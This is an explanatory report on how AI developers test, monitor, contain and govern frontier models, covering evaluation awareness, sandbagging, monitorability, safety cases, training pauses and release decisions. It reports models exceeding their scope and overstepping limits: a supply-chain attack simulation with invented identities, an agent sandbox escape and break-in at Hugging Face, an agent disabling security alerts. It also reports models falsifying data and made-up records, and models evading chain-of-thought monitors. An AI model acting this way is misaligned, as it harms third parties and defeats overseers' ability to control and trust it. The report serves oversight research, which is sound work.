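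The forecast uses only the most dangerous prompts in the test, usually the top ten. Jones and colleagues found that if *p* is the highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts, −log *p* shrinks by roughly the same proportion each time *n* grows tenfold. They derive this pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

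In a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, the highest elicitation probability is one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the tenth highest is one in a billion (10⁻⁹). About one prompt in 1,000 is therefore as dangerous as the worst, and one in 100 is as dangerous as the tenth worst. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 thus cuts the exponent by a third, from 9 to 6. If each further tenfold increase also cuts it by a third, the exponent falls to 4 for 10,000 prompts, about 2.7 for 100,000 and about 1.8 for a million. The worst of a million prompts would then produce the harmful reply about once in 60 tries, even though the developer would almost certainly have seen no harmful replies in the original test.

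The experiments covered instructions for making dangerous chemicals and attempts by a model to gain power. The forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many prompts as the researchers had tested. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is a wide margin, but a test without forecasting would put the risk at zero.

The method has two weaknesses that more data won't fix. It relies on real users sending the same sort of prompts as the testers, but attackers look for prompts that nobody has tried. Researchers also have to specify the harmful behaviour before testing. The method would be even harder to apply to an agent that works for hours, because such a task can go wrong in countless ways and has no single reply whose probability researchers could calculate.

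### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

These tests assume that a model behaves the same way when tested as it does elsewhere. However, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and mostly measure it by searching the model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested.

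OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) presented tests for scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. OpenAI did this work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They also made an early measurement of how often a model's reasoning mentions being tested. In an experimental OpenAI training run, the share of episodes with such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6%.

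Later figures are higher. Rathod gives 29% for Claude Mythos Preview. When Apollo tested Astra before release, it found such remarks in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 made them in 27.7% of samples at the second-highest setting. Only the Astra and GPT-5.5 figures can be fairly compared, because the others come from different tests.

Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them. In a simulated research task, for example, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate about 200 times lower than Sol's 36 of 100.

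Recognising a test doesn't affect the result if the model would have acted the same way anyway. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. OpenAI now distinguishes "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the model, from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that spoils the test. Another model assigns these labels by reading the chain of thought, so OpenAI cautions that a label doesn't establish a cause. A model could also recognise a test without writing it down, in which case figures based on these labels are too low.

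Developers have tried several remedies:

- Anthropic added a classifier to Petri that flags implausible behaviour by the auditor, as well as 70 new scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes these changes. They can remove clumsy clues, but a more capable model may notice subtler ones.
- Replayed ChatGPT conversations produce about as much awareness as real ones. The method works less well for agents. Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of the replayed Codex tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mix of models.
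- OpenAI also set aside the replays in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring only if a model that recognises a test usually mentions it.
- Suppressing the internal patterns, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, gets round that problem but may disturb the model in other ways.

Sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms, also makes a capability test unreliable. If testers suspect it, they can train the model on good answers and see whether its score rises sharply. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues showed in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) that training on a few good demonstrations often restored an ability that researchers had deliberately hidden. This method requires good answers, though, and there may be none for the most advanced tasks.

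OpenAI admits in the Astra system card, quoted by Transformer, that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, told Transformer he was "very worried" that Astra was already doing this on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. No published measurements support his suspicion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found no instance of Astra sabotaging safety research in its simulations. But such tests would have the most difficulty detecting sabotage in which a model does slightly worse work than it can.

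### How developers measure monitorability

If tests can miss rare or deliberately hidden behaviour, a developer has to rely more on catching misconduct as it happens. OpenAI measures how well this would work by giving a model a task, then asking a second model, the monitor, a question about what the first model did. The testers already know the answer to that question. They might add a hint to an exam question and ask the monitor whether the hint changed the model's answer, or set a programming task that can't be done honestly and ask whether the model meant to cheat.

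The score is the share of cheating runs that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of honest runs that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating runs and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores zero because it clears no honest ones.

OpenAI repeats the tests, giving the monitor only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both. Astra did worse than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor had only the chain of thought, and generally did worse when it had both. This is mainly because Astra writes less and often leaves out the evidence the monitor needs. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, most of the gap closed, though not in every test.

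Astra scored as easier to monitor than Sol when the monitor saw only actions, but part of this improvement is not reassuring. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding the leak.

OpenAI also has tests that, unlike these, push the model to evade the monitor. One measures whether a model can control its chain of thought on request, such as by writing it entirely in lower case. Developers want a low score, because a model that can't control the form of its reasoning probably can't disguise the content either. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI doesn't yet know why the success rate rose so sharply.

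In another test, OpenAI told Astra to carry out a hidden act of sabotage in a copy of the company's own systems. A specialised monitor with access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught almost all of the successful attempts. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes failed to give such attempts top priority, the level that immediately alerts the security team.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, and concludes that the danger may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning. But AISI's tests suggest that the tasks Astra can do without writing any reasoning may be about ten times as long as before, measured by how long they take a person. AISI also found, in a November 2026 case study, that the way testers select attacks can undermine a claim that a monitor is reliable.

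OpenAI released Astra despite the decline, arguing that the main protection is the model's good behaviour and that monitoring is an extra layer. This argument is weaker because the two are not independent. Some of the best evidence for Astra's good behaviour, including the replayed Codex tasks, comes from monitors that read its chain of thought.

### The UK simulation of a supply-chain attack

OpenAI's honeypot test was based on real incidents in which models under evaluation had carried out supply-chain attacks, planting malicious code in software that the target depended on. The test suggested that Astra was much less likely than Sol to attack something outside its task, but AISI's results, published on 28 September 2026, suggest the opposite.

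For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) ran 100 scenarios five times each in an internal version of Petri, mostly with Claude Opus 5 as the auditor. Astra could not reach any real network or person. It ran at its highest reasoning setting, with its cyber classifiers, the filters designed to block such attacks, switched off. In each scenario, the model had to solve a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The instructions listed the parts of the network that were in scope, which did not include the public internet, but nothing explicitly ruled it out.

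According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra tried, without being asked, to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29.2% of runs. During these attempts, it invented identities to deceive the software's maintainers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to deliver malicious code in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, but GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios than the others, so its result is less certain.

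AISI designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour and removed a safeguard that would probably have blocked much of it, so the figures don't predict how often Astra would behave this way in ordinary use. The comparison between the models is more informative, though a higher rate may partly reflect greater skill. A model that doesn't come up with a supply-chain attack, or gets stuck early, scores well on this test even if it is no more likely to respect limits.

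Unclear instructions explain much, but not all, of the result. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often caused trouble and added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, and those four are hard to attribute to a misunderstanding. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It always received an automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this message as approval, sometimes after writing in its reasoning that the message was probably automated.

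AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra often questioned whether its surroundings were real and correctly identified some of the auditor's mistakes. If it attacked only because it had inferred that nobody could get hurt, the result would be much less worrying. AISI thinks this inference may explain some of the behaviour.

There are two reasons to doubt that Astra's belief that it is in a simulation explains all of its misbehavior. In earlier incidents, models from other companies declared parts of the real world to be simulated and then acted on them, so such a belief is not much protection. The Astra system card also reports an earlier round of AISI's tests, in which the model misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%). AISI then made the simulation more realistic, and the published rate was higher. The two rounds may differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence against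 the idea that Astra attacks only when it recognizes the simulation.

The honeypot and the AISI simulation both test whether a model will go beyond its assignment when the assignment is too hard, but Astra and Sol rank in opposite orders on the two. Perhaps Astra learned in training to leave the test's own infrastructure alone without learning the broader principle of staying within its assignment.

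### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day AISI published its results, news broke that OpenAI had shelved the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), attributed this to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to a concern that existing protections might not be enough for future models. The two explanations are compatible, since safeguards matter more when a model oversteps its scope more often.

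The decision is a rare public case of a behaviour test stopping a release without any finding that the model had crossed a new capability threshold. It's hard to learn much more from it because OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the tests or said what score would have passed. GPT-6 Astra had also gone beyond its scope in AISI's early tests, but OpenAI released it with safeguards.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about two weeks before TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported on it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that it broke into a simulated company network in all 12 of AISI's attempts. That result shows capability, but outsiders can't tell from it whether GPT-6.2 stays within its scope more reliably than GPT-6.1 did, or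 whether OpenAI decided that stronger safeguards would make up for any lack of improvement.

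## What is reviewed while a model is still being trained and used inside the company?

A developer can use a model internally even while withholding it from the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that frontier companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months of testing and improvement before a possible release. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A review just before release therefore comes after weeks of internal use in which the model could already have done damage.

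Internal use can also reveal faults that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work on hard, open-ended problems for long periods. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited use by staff, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, so it paused access and built new evaluations from them. Using failures to improve tests in this way is sensible, provided that the first failures are mild.

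### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal evaluation of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment without internet access and removed their usual guardrails. The agents got round the isolation and broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, then into systems at Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article. METR carried out its own investigation and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

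The first sign of trouble came on 4 July, when an internal service that the agents had been misusing became unstable and stopped. OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage.

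OpenAI had assumed that the isolation would hold. Running the agents without guardrails was reasonable only on that assumption, because there was no other safeguard between a capable model and the outside world. The company has since accepted that isolation alone cannot contain its strongest models, and called the incident a "warning shot". A stricter review before release would not have helped, since OpenAI had no plan to release the main model involved.

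### What OpenAI requires at each stage

OpenAI's scheme, published on 18 November 2026, combines four kinds of protection so that if one fails, another may prevent the harm or at least raise an alarm. Alignment is meant to make the model behave as intended, isolation limits what it can reach, other controls block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring allows people to step in. The emphasis changes as the model moves from research to internal and then external deployment.

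| Stage | Where the model works | Evidence OpenAI wants first | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments | Safety documentation for large training runs, still in development | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' ordinary work, outside the isolation | Tests of alignment and monitorability, including replayed Codex tasks | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
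| External deployment | Products open to customers | Further alignment and safety tests, automated attacks on the model, a review of alerts from internal use and, for the strongest models, outside tests | Alignment, filters and later investigation of suspicious users |

OpenAI gives three reasons for strict controls on models used in research. These models have not finished safety training or passed pre-release reviews. Researchers also use them in larger groups than customers do. For example, OpenAI assigned 10,000 agents to a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. During training, models also take enormous numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

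The company now has a central system for stopping research work, called the Control Room. When someone gives the order, the models stop producing output within 35 seconds. This system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include an off-switch in a program. If the Control Room breaks down, frontier models in research also stop.

Isolation gives less protection once employees connect a model to the company's code and Slack messages. At this point, OpenAI adds the filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses in its public products, and by default it requires employees who use Codex to have an automatic reviewer check risky actions. But it relies much more than before on the model's own good behavior.

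OpenAI says that alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm during research, but soon afterwards it gives the model access to its source code and relies more heavily on alignment. The justification must be that the model has completed more safety training and passed the behaviour tests in between. Those tests therefore matter a great deal, even though they can miss rare failures and can be unreliable when a model recognises that it is being tested.

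Developers can partly check their tests against records of internal use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that was told by its user not to send Slack messages, took this to include notifications from the monitoring system, and disabled the security alerts. That scenario would have been hard to anticipate. The company also found that models that often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real work than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in practice, so the tests were useful for comparing models even when they misjudged how often a model would respect warnings in real work.

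Internal records have other weaknesses besides reflecting the unusual requests of an AI company's staff. The mix of tasks changes from month to month, and when a safeguard blocks an action, the records don't show what the model would have done next. A serious failure might also not have happened yet, so OpenAI has auditor agents search for ways to make a model misbehave, changing the task after each attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and replacing lost records with made-up ones without telling the user.

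### What monitoring costs and how fast it works

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring that begin with probes of the model's internal activity. If a probe finds something suspicious, a second model reads the first model's reasoning and actions. An investigating agent can then go through the whole transcript and decide whether to call a person. The probes check every token, while the later reviewers, which take more compute, need to look only at what the probes pass on.

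In August, OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored, Help Net Security reported. Inference means running a model rather than updating its weights, so the company needs roughly one extra chip for every five that run a monitored model. The extra compute varies with the kind of work.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed an important security boundary, the staff on duty have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. An agent could therefore run for about an hour after the first suspicion, even if everyone meets these limits.

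OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July break-in to test whether the new system would have caught it. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, which would have been ample time to stop them. The 20% and 30-hour figures both come from OpenAI. The company also built the system after studying this incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how well it would detect a new kind of attack. The replay also can't show whether the people who received the alert would have understood it in time.

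In a real incident on 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet through a configuration error while working on a task that involved searching for information, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But OpenAI didn't stop the work for another two and a half hours, much longer than its own half-hour rule seems to allow. If people spent most of that time working out what had happened, an off-switch that acts in 35 seconds would have made little difference. OpenAI's November scheme addresses the delay more directly by automatically stopping a research job when the system detects that a model has reached the internet.

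Monitoring may also become less effective as models improve. OpenAI used GPT-6.2 Astra internally before releasing it, and in some tests the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes this finding from the system card and argues that OpenAI has no apparent plan to fix the problem. He accepts that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

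### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

Anthropic relies more on a written argument. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's 2025 policy, which called for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report makes a similar case for the company's current models. By contrast, under Google DeepMind's 2025 rules, when a model's test score reached an alert threshold, the company drew up a response plan for its internal safety councils to review and approve.

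If a company publishes an alert threshold in advance, it can't easily explain away a result that crosses it, but a model that stays below the threshold gets less attention. In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind also assumed that if this model stayed below an alert threshold, any model developed before the next regular round of tests would stay below the dangerous level. A company could therefore use a new model internally for some time based on its predecessor's results.

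Neither quoted rule mentions internal use, so it is unclear how much of either process had to happen before employees could start using a model. OpenAI's scheme is clearer about this, but it is only a few weeks old, and the company had an unusually strong reason to write it.

### A safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind has, however, published a detailed argument, called a safety case, about internal deployment in particular. Industries in which accidents can kill people have long used safety cases, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI developers should also be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

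In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it had goals its developers never intended. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth (the ability to act without its overseers noticing) at the level of the best humans and at least basic situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in).
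2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The argument assumes that a model needs both stealth and awareness to be able to cause severe harm, and that this model lacks at least one of them. It follows that the model can't cause severe harm. This design is attractive because only one of the two abilities has to be missing, and it doesn't require proof that the model is aligned, which nobody knows how to provide.

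In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument with methods from safety engineering. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months, mostly using published material. They praised Google DeepMind for explaining its reasoning clearly, listing some of the objections itself and making its tests public, but they found serious problems with both of the argument's premises.

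Google DeepMind supported the first premise by arguing that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy, so an AI under similar oversight couldn't either. The reviewers replied by citing two accidents that required no stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and led to losses of over $460 million.

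The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two. Barrett and colleagues put the lower limit for severe harm at $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's losses fall short of the financial threshold. Google DeepMind could answer that these were mistakes and its argument concerns deliberate sabotage, but for a misaligned model with permission to publish an update, getting one bad change accepted would be enough, even if everybody noticed afterwards. The first premise seems more plausible for slow sabotage, where a model has to remain undetected through many steps.

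The second premise depends on test results. The reviewers thought these results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on the specific tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. Google DeepMind also hadn't ruled out sandbagging. This matters especially here because a model that was very good at stealth might hide it by deliberately failing the stealth tests, which would make low scores least reliable when the premise was false.

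Other problems came from undefined terms. Phuong and colleagues didn't say how much harm counts as severe, whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory it might have in use, or what "internal deployment" meant. It could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google, whose roughly 185,000 employees look after products such as Android, Chrome and Gmail. The same test results might justify using a model to draft research notes but not to edit the code of a browser used all over the world, because the risks are very different.

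The case also included nothing about when it would expire. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so the developer is working to add the abilities that are missing according to the case. They wanted the case to include a description of the behaviour that would show it no longer held.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used this case to make a decision or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a decision, though a research exercise may leave more unfinished. They also regard the gaps as typical of the whole field. Time may be the most practical difficulty. One round of review took this part-time team three months, twice the six weeks for which Anthropic is known to have used Mythos Preview internally. Reviewers would have to work much faster, or start during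 training, to influence a decision about internal use.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed starting safety reviews even earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal covers only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment.

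The Indian Express describes the main recommendations. Developers should check training tasks for ways to cheat and penalise models that exploit them, so that training doesn't reward misconduct. They should track how often models recognise tests, and set rates at which further progress is blocked. Automated graders shouldn't see the chain of thought, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, making it harder to monitor. Developers should also use versions of the model saved during training to attack their own sandboxes, after analysing whether that is safe, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

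These precautions are sensible, and several respond directly to what went wrong in the summer. But they are not yet a safety case, which would also have to state how much risk remains once they are in place and give evidence that this risk is acceptable. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework.

The main objection to this approach is that AI safety cases can't be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI concedes this and attributes it to the new complexity that appears at each level of capability. Engineers who certify a new aircraft can use what the industry has learned about how parts failed in earlier ones. AI developers can rely on past models much less, because the next model may have abilities the last one lacked. OpenAI warns that evidence about one generation may not be enough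 for the next.

Barrett and colleagues add that behavioural tests, however good, can't by themselves justify such a high-stakes decision when nobody understands the model's internal workings. Aviation, carmaking, nuclear power and medical devices all require evidence about the product and also about the organisation, such as how it finds hazards and who can stop the work. OpenAI's proposal includes some of this, such as guidelines for investigating incidents.

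A weak safety case can still be useful, although the objection is right about rigour. Google DeepMind stated its premises explicitly enough for outsiders to find faults in them, which they couldn't have done with a general assurance that the model was safe. OpenAI invited a similar test in November, when it agreed that Apollo Research would assess four claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, lists them: that training gave models no incentive to subvert safeguards, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim may be the hardest to support, given GPT-6.2's results.

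### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

Until such arguments exist, the clearest sign that an internal review has authority is that it stops work. OpenAI paused its work on frontier models several times between July and October, and explained most of the summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Condition for resuming |
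|---|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Work in research clusters in which models could run code or use tools with internet access | The break-in at Hugging Face | A more restricted way to run code, and an assessment of each piece of work |
| From 7 August | Work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls | Early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Transfer to upgraded environments |
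| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | The break-in and the evidence about Astra | Stronger environments that had withstood simulated attacks, and wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same two developments | Smaller runs to check behaviour and safeguards, and more evidence of alignment |
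| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | The agent that reached an outside chatbot | An investigation and two further independent barriers |

Most of the conditions concern containment, which engineers can check by attacking the barriers. For the largest run, however, OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment and did not say publicly how much would be enough. It described the run as on hold on 18 August and restarted it ten days later, as it disclosed in its account of Astra. The company may well have gathered good evidence by then, but outsiders had no standard to compare it with. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but OpenAI did not announce that agreement until November.

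The September incident happened 23 days after the largest run restarted. OpenAI had evidently not closed every route to the internet in August, even though it had attacked its own environments to look for gaps. But the expanded monitoring caught the agent within minutes, whereas in July OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until after Hugging Face's announcement.

OpenAI chose the length of each pause and bore the consequences. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company later cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards, which would keep cautious developers from losing ground to rivals. All the pauses in the table followed an incident or an alarming test result. Anthropic, by contrast, said its later decision to delay pretraining new models by six weeks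 was unrelated to any security incident, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

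## Who decides whether a model is released, and who can check that decision?

OpenAI itself decided when each of its 2026 pauses began and ended, and it decides on releases in much the same way. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision.

### The path of a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reads its Capabilities Reports. If the group finds that a model has crossed a threshold, the model also needs a Safeguards Report. According to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this report should list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, match each to particular safeguards, give evidence that those safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk.

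Staff choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard. To support a claim that malicious users can't get past the model's refusals, they might measure how much effort expert attackers need to do so. To support a claim that monitoring would catch such users, they might measure how many accounts testers can create without detection, or how long the company takes to fix a newly discovered way round the refusals. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests with the safeguards switched on, but it now considers that method flawed. A model that refuses every question on a test would look safe, even if a persistent attacker could still get the answers.

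The group then weighs both reports and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can find the safeguards sufficient and recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice or decide without it, and the framework says the group can't "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, so leadership could quietly decline to reappoint someone who opposed too many releases.

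Only OpenAI's board of directors can overrule the chief executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, but the framework doesn't say that a case goes to the committee automatically when leadership rejects the safety group's advice. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. OpenAI publishes the results and its reasons for releasing the model, but it doesn't promise to publish the recommendation. Readers of a system card may therefore be unable to tell whether the safety group agreed with the release.

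### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the release decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They judged whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough, and they informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can choose a majority of its directors. The Trust could eventually replace directors who kept approving dangerous releases, but its power to choose directors does not let it veto an individual release.

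Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now presents much of its argument in Risk Reports that cover several models at once, which gives outsiders more reasoning to examine. METR has reviewed several of these reports. In May, it concluded that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low (METR, 2026).

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Under its 2025 rules, if a model reached a Critical Capability Level, the company could make it generally available only after one of these councils had judged the safety case adequate. The councils have a stronger role than OpenAI's advisory group because their approval is required, but Google chooses their members.

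### The conflict of interest

All three companies judge the evidence themselves and also gain from a release. Global News reports that Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, so it now has public shareholders to satisfy as well.

This can affect a decision even when everyone involved is honest. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, says that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which also cites several cases collected by The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies.

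In one of those cases, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems, in February 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", but a spokesperson said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied because Deep Think ran on that model. Google later added that it had done further safety tests. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model. Whether or not the suspicion is correct, the size of the improvement seems to call for published evaluations.

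In August 2025 xAI, the maker of the Grok models, said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The limit was more precise than OpenAI's "many" critical systems, but it didn't prevent the release because xAI also decided which models it covered.

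Developers reply that nobody else could do the job, because they know their systems best, have the data, and can act in days, whereas a regulator might need years. Gallagher accepts that this was a reasonable case for letting companies lead at first.

Two METR employees and a third researcher investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They initially had only two days on site, and eventually had six. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. OpenAI's own staff would have known better where to look.

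But these outsiders were short of time and access, and the developer controls both. When companies have given outsiders access, even small teams have found problems that the companies' own experts had missed. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, did the same at OpenAI in October, with similar results, according to METR's list of its work.

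Security is a better argument for keeping outsiders at a distance, since each person with access to a model gives thieves another possible way to reach it. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. This risk is a reason to make outsiders work on the company's own machines, but not to let the company be the only judge.

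### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. For such a model, the framework's table of thresholds requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment".

According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It also said it had no robust way to test for this ability. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

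OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The table describes the risks beside the safeguards meant to address them. One risk is that a model could get round OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If each safeguard addresses a risk listed beside it, protection against misalignment might be necessary only for autonomous models. A second table also lists a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy.

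The critics' reading fits the text better. The instruction's only condition is large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy. The second table calls for a misalignment report if a model is High "in any of the Tracked Categories", also with no condition about autonomy.

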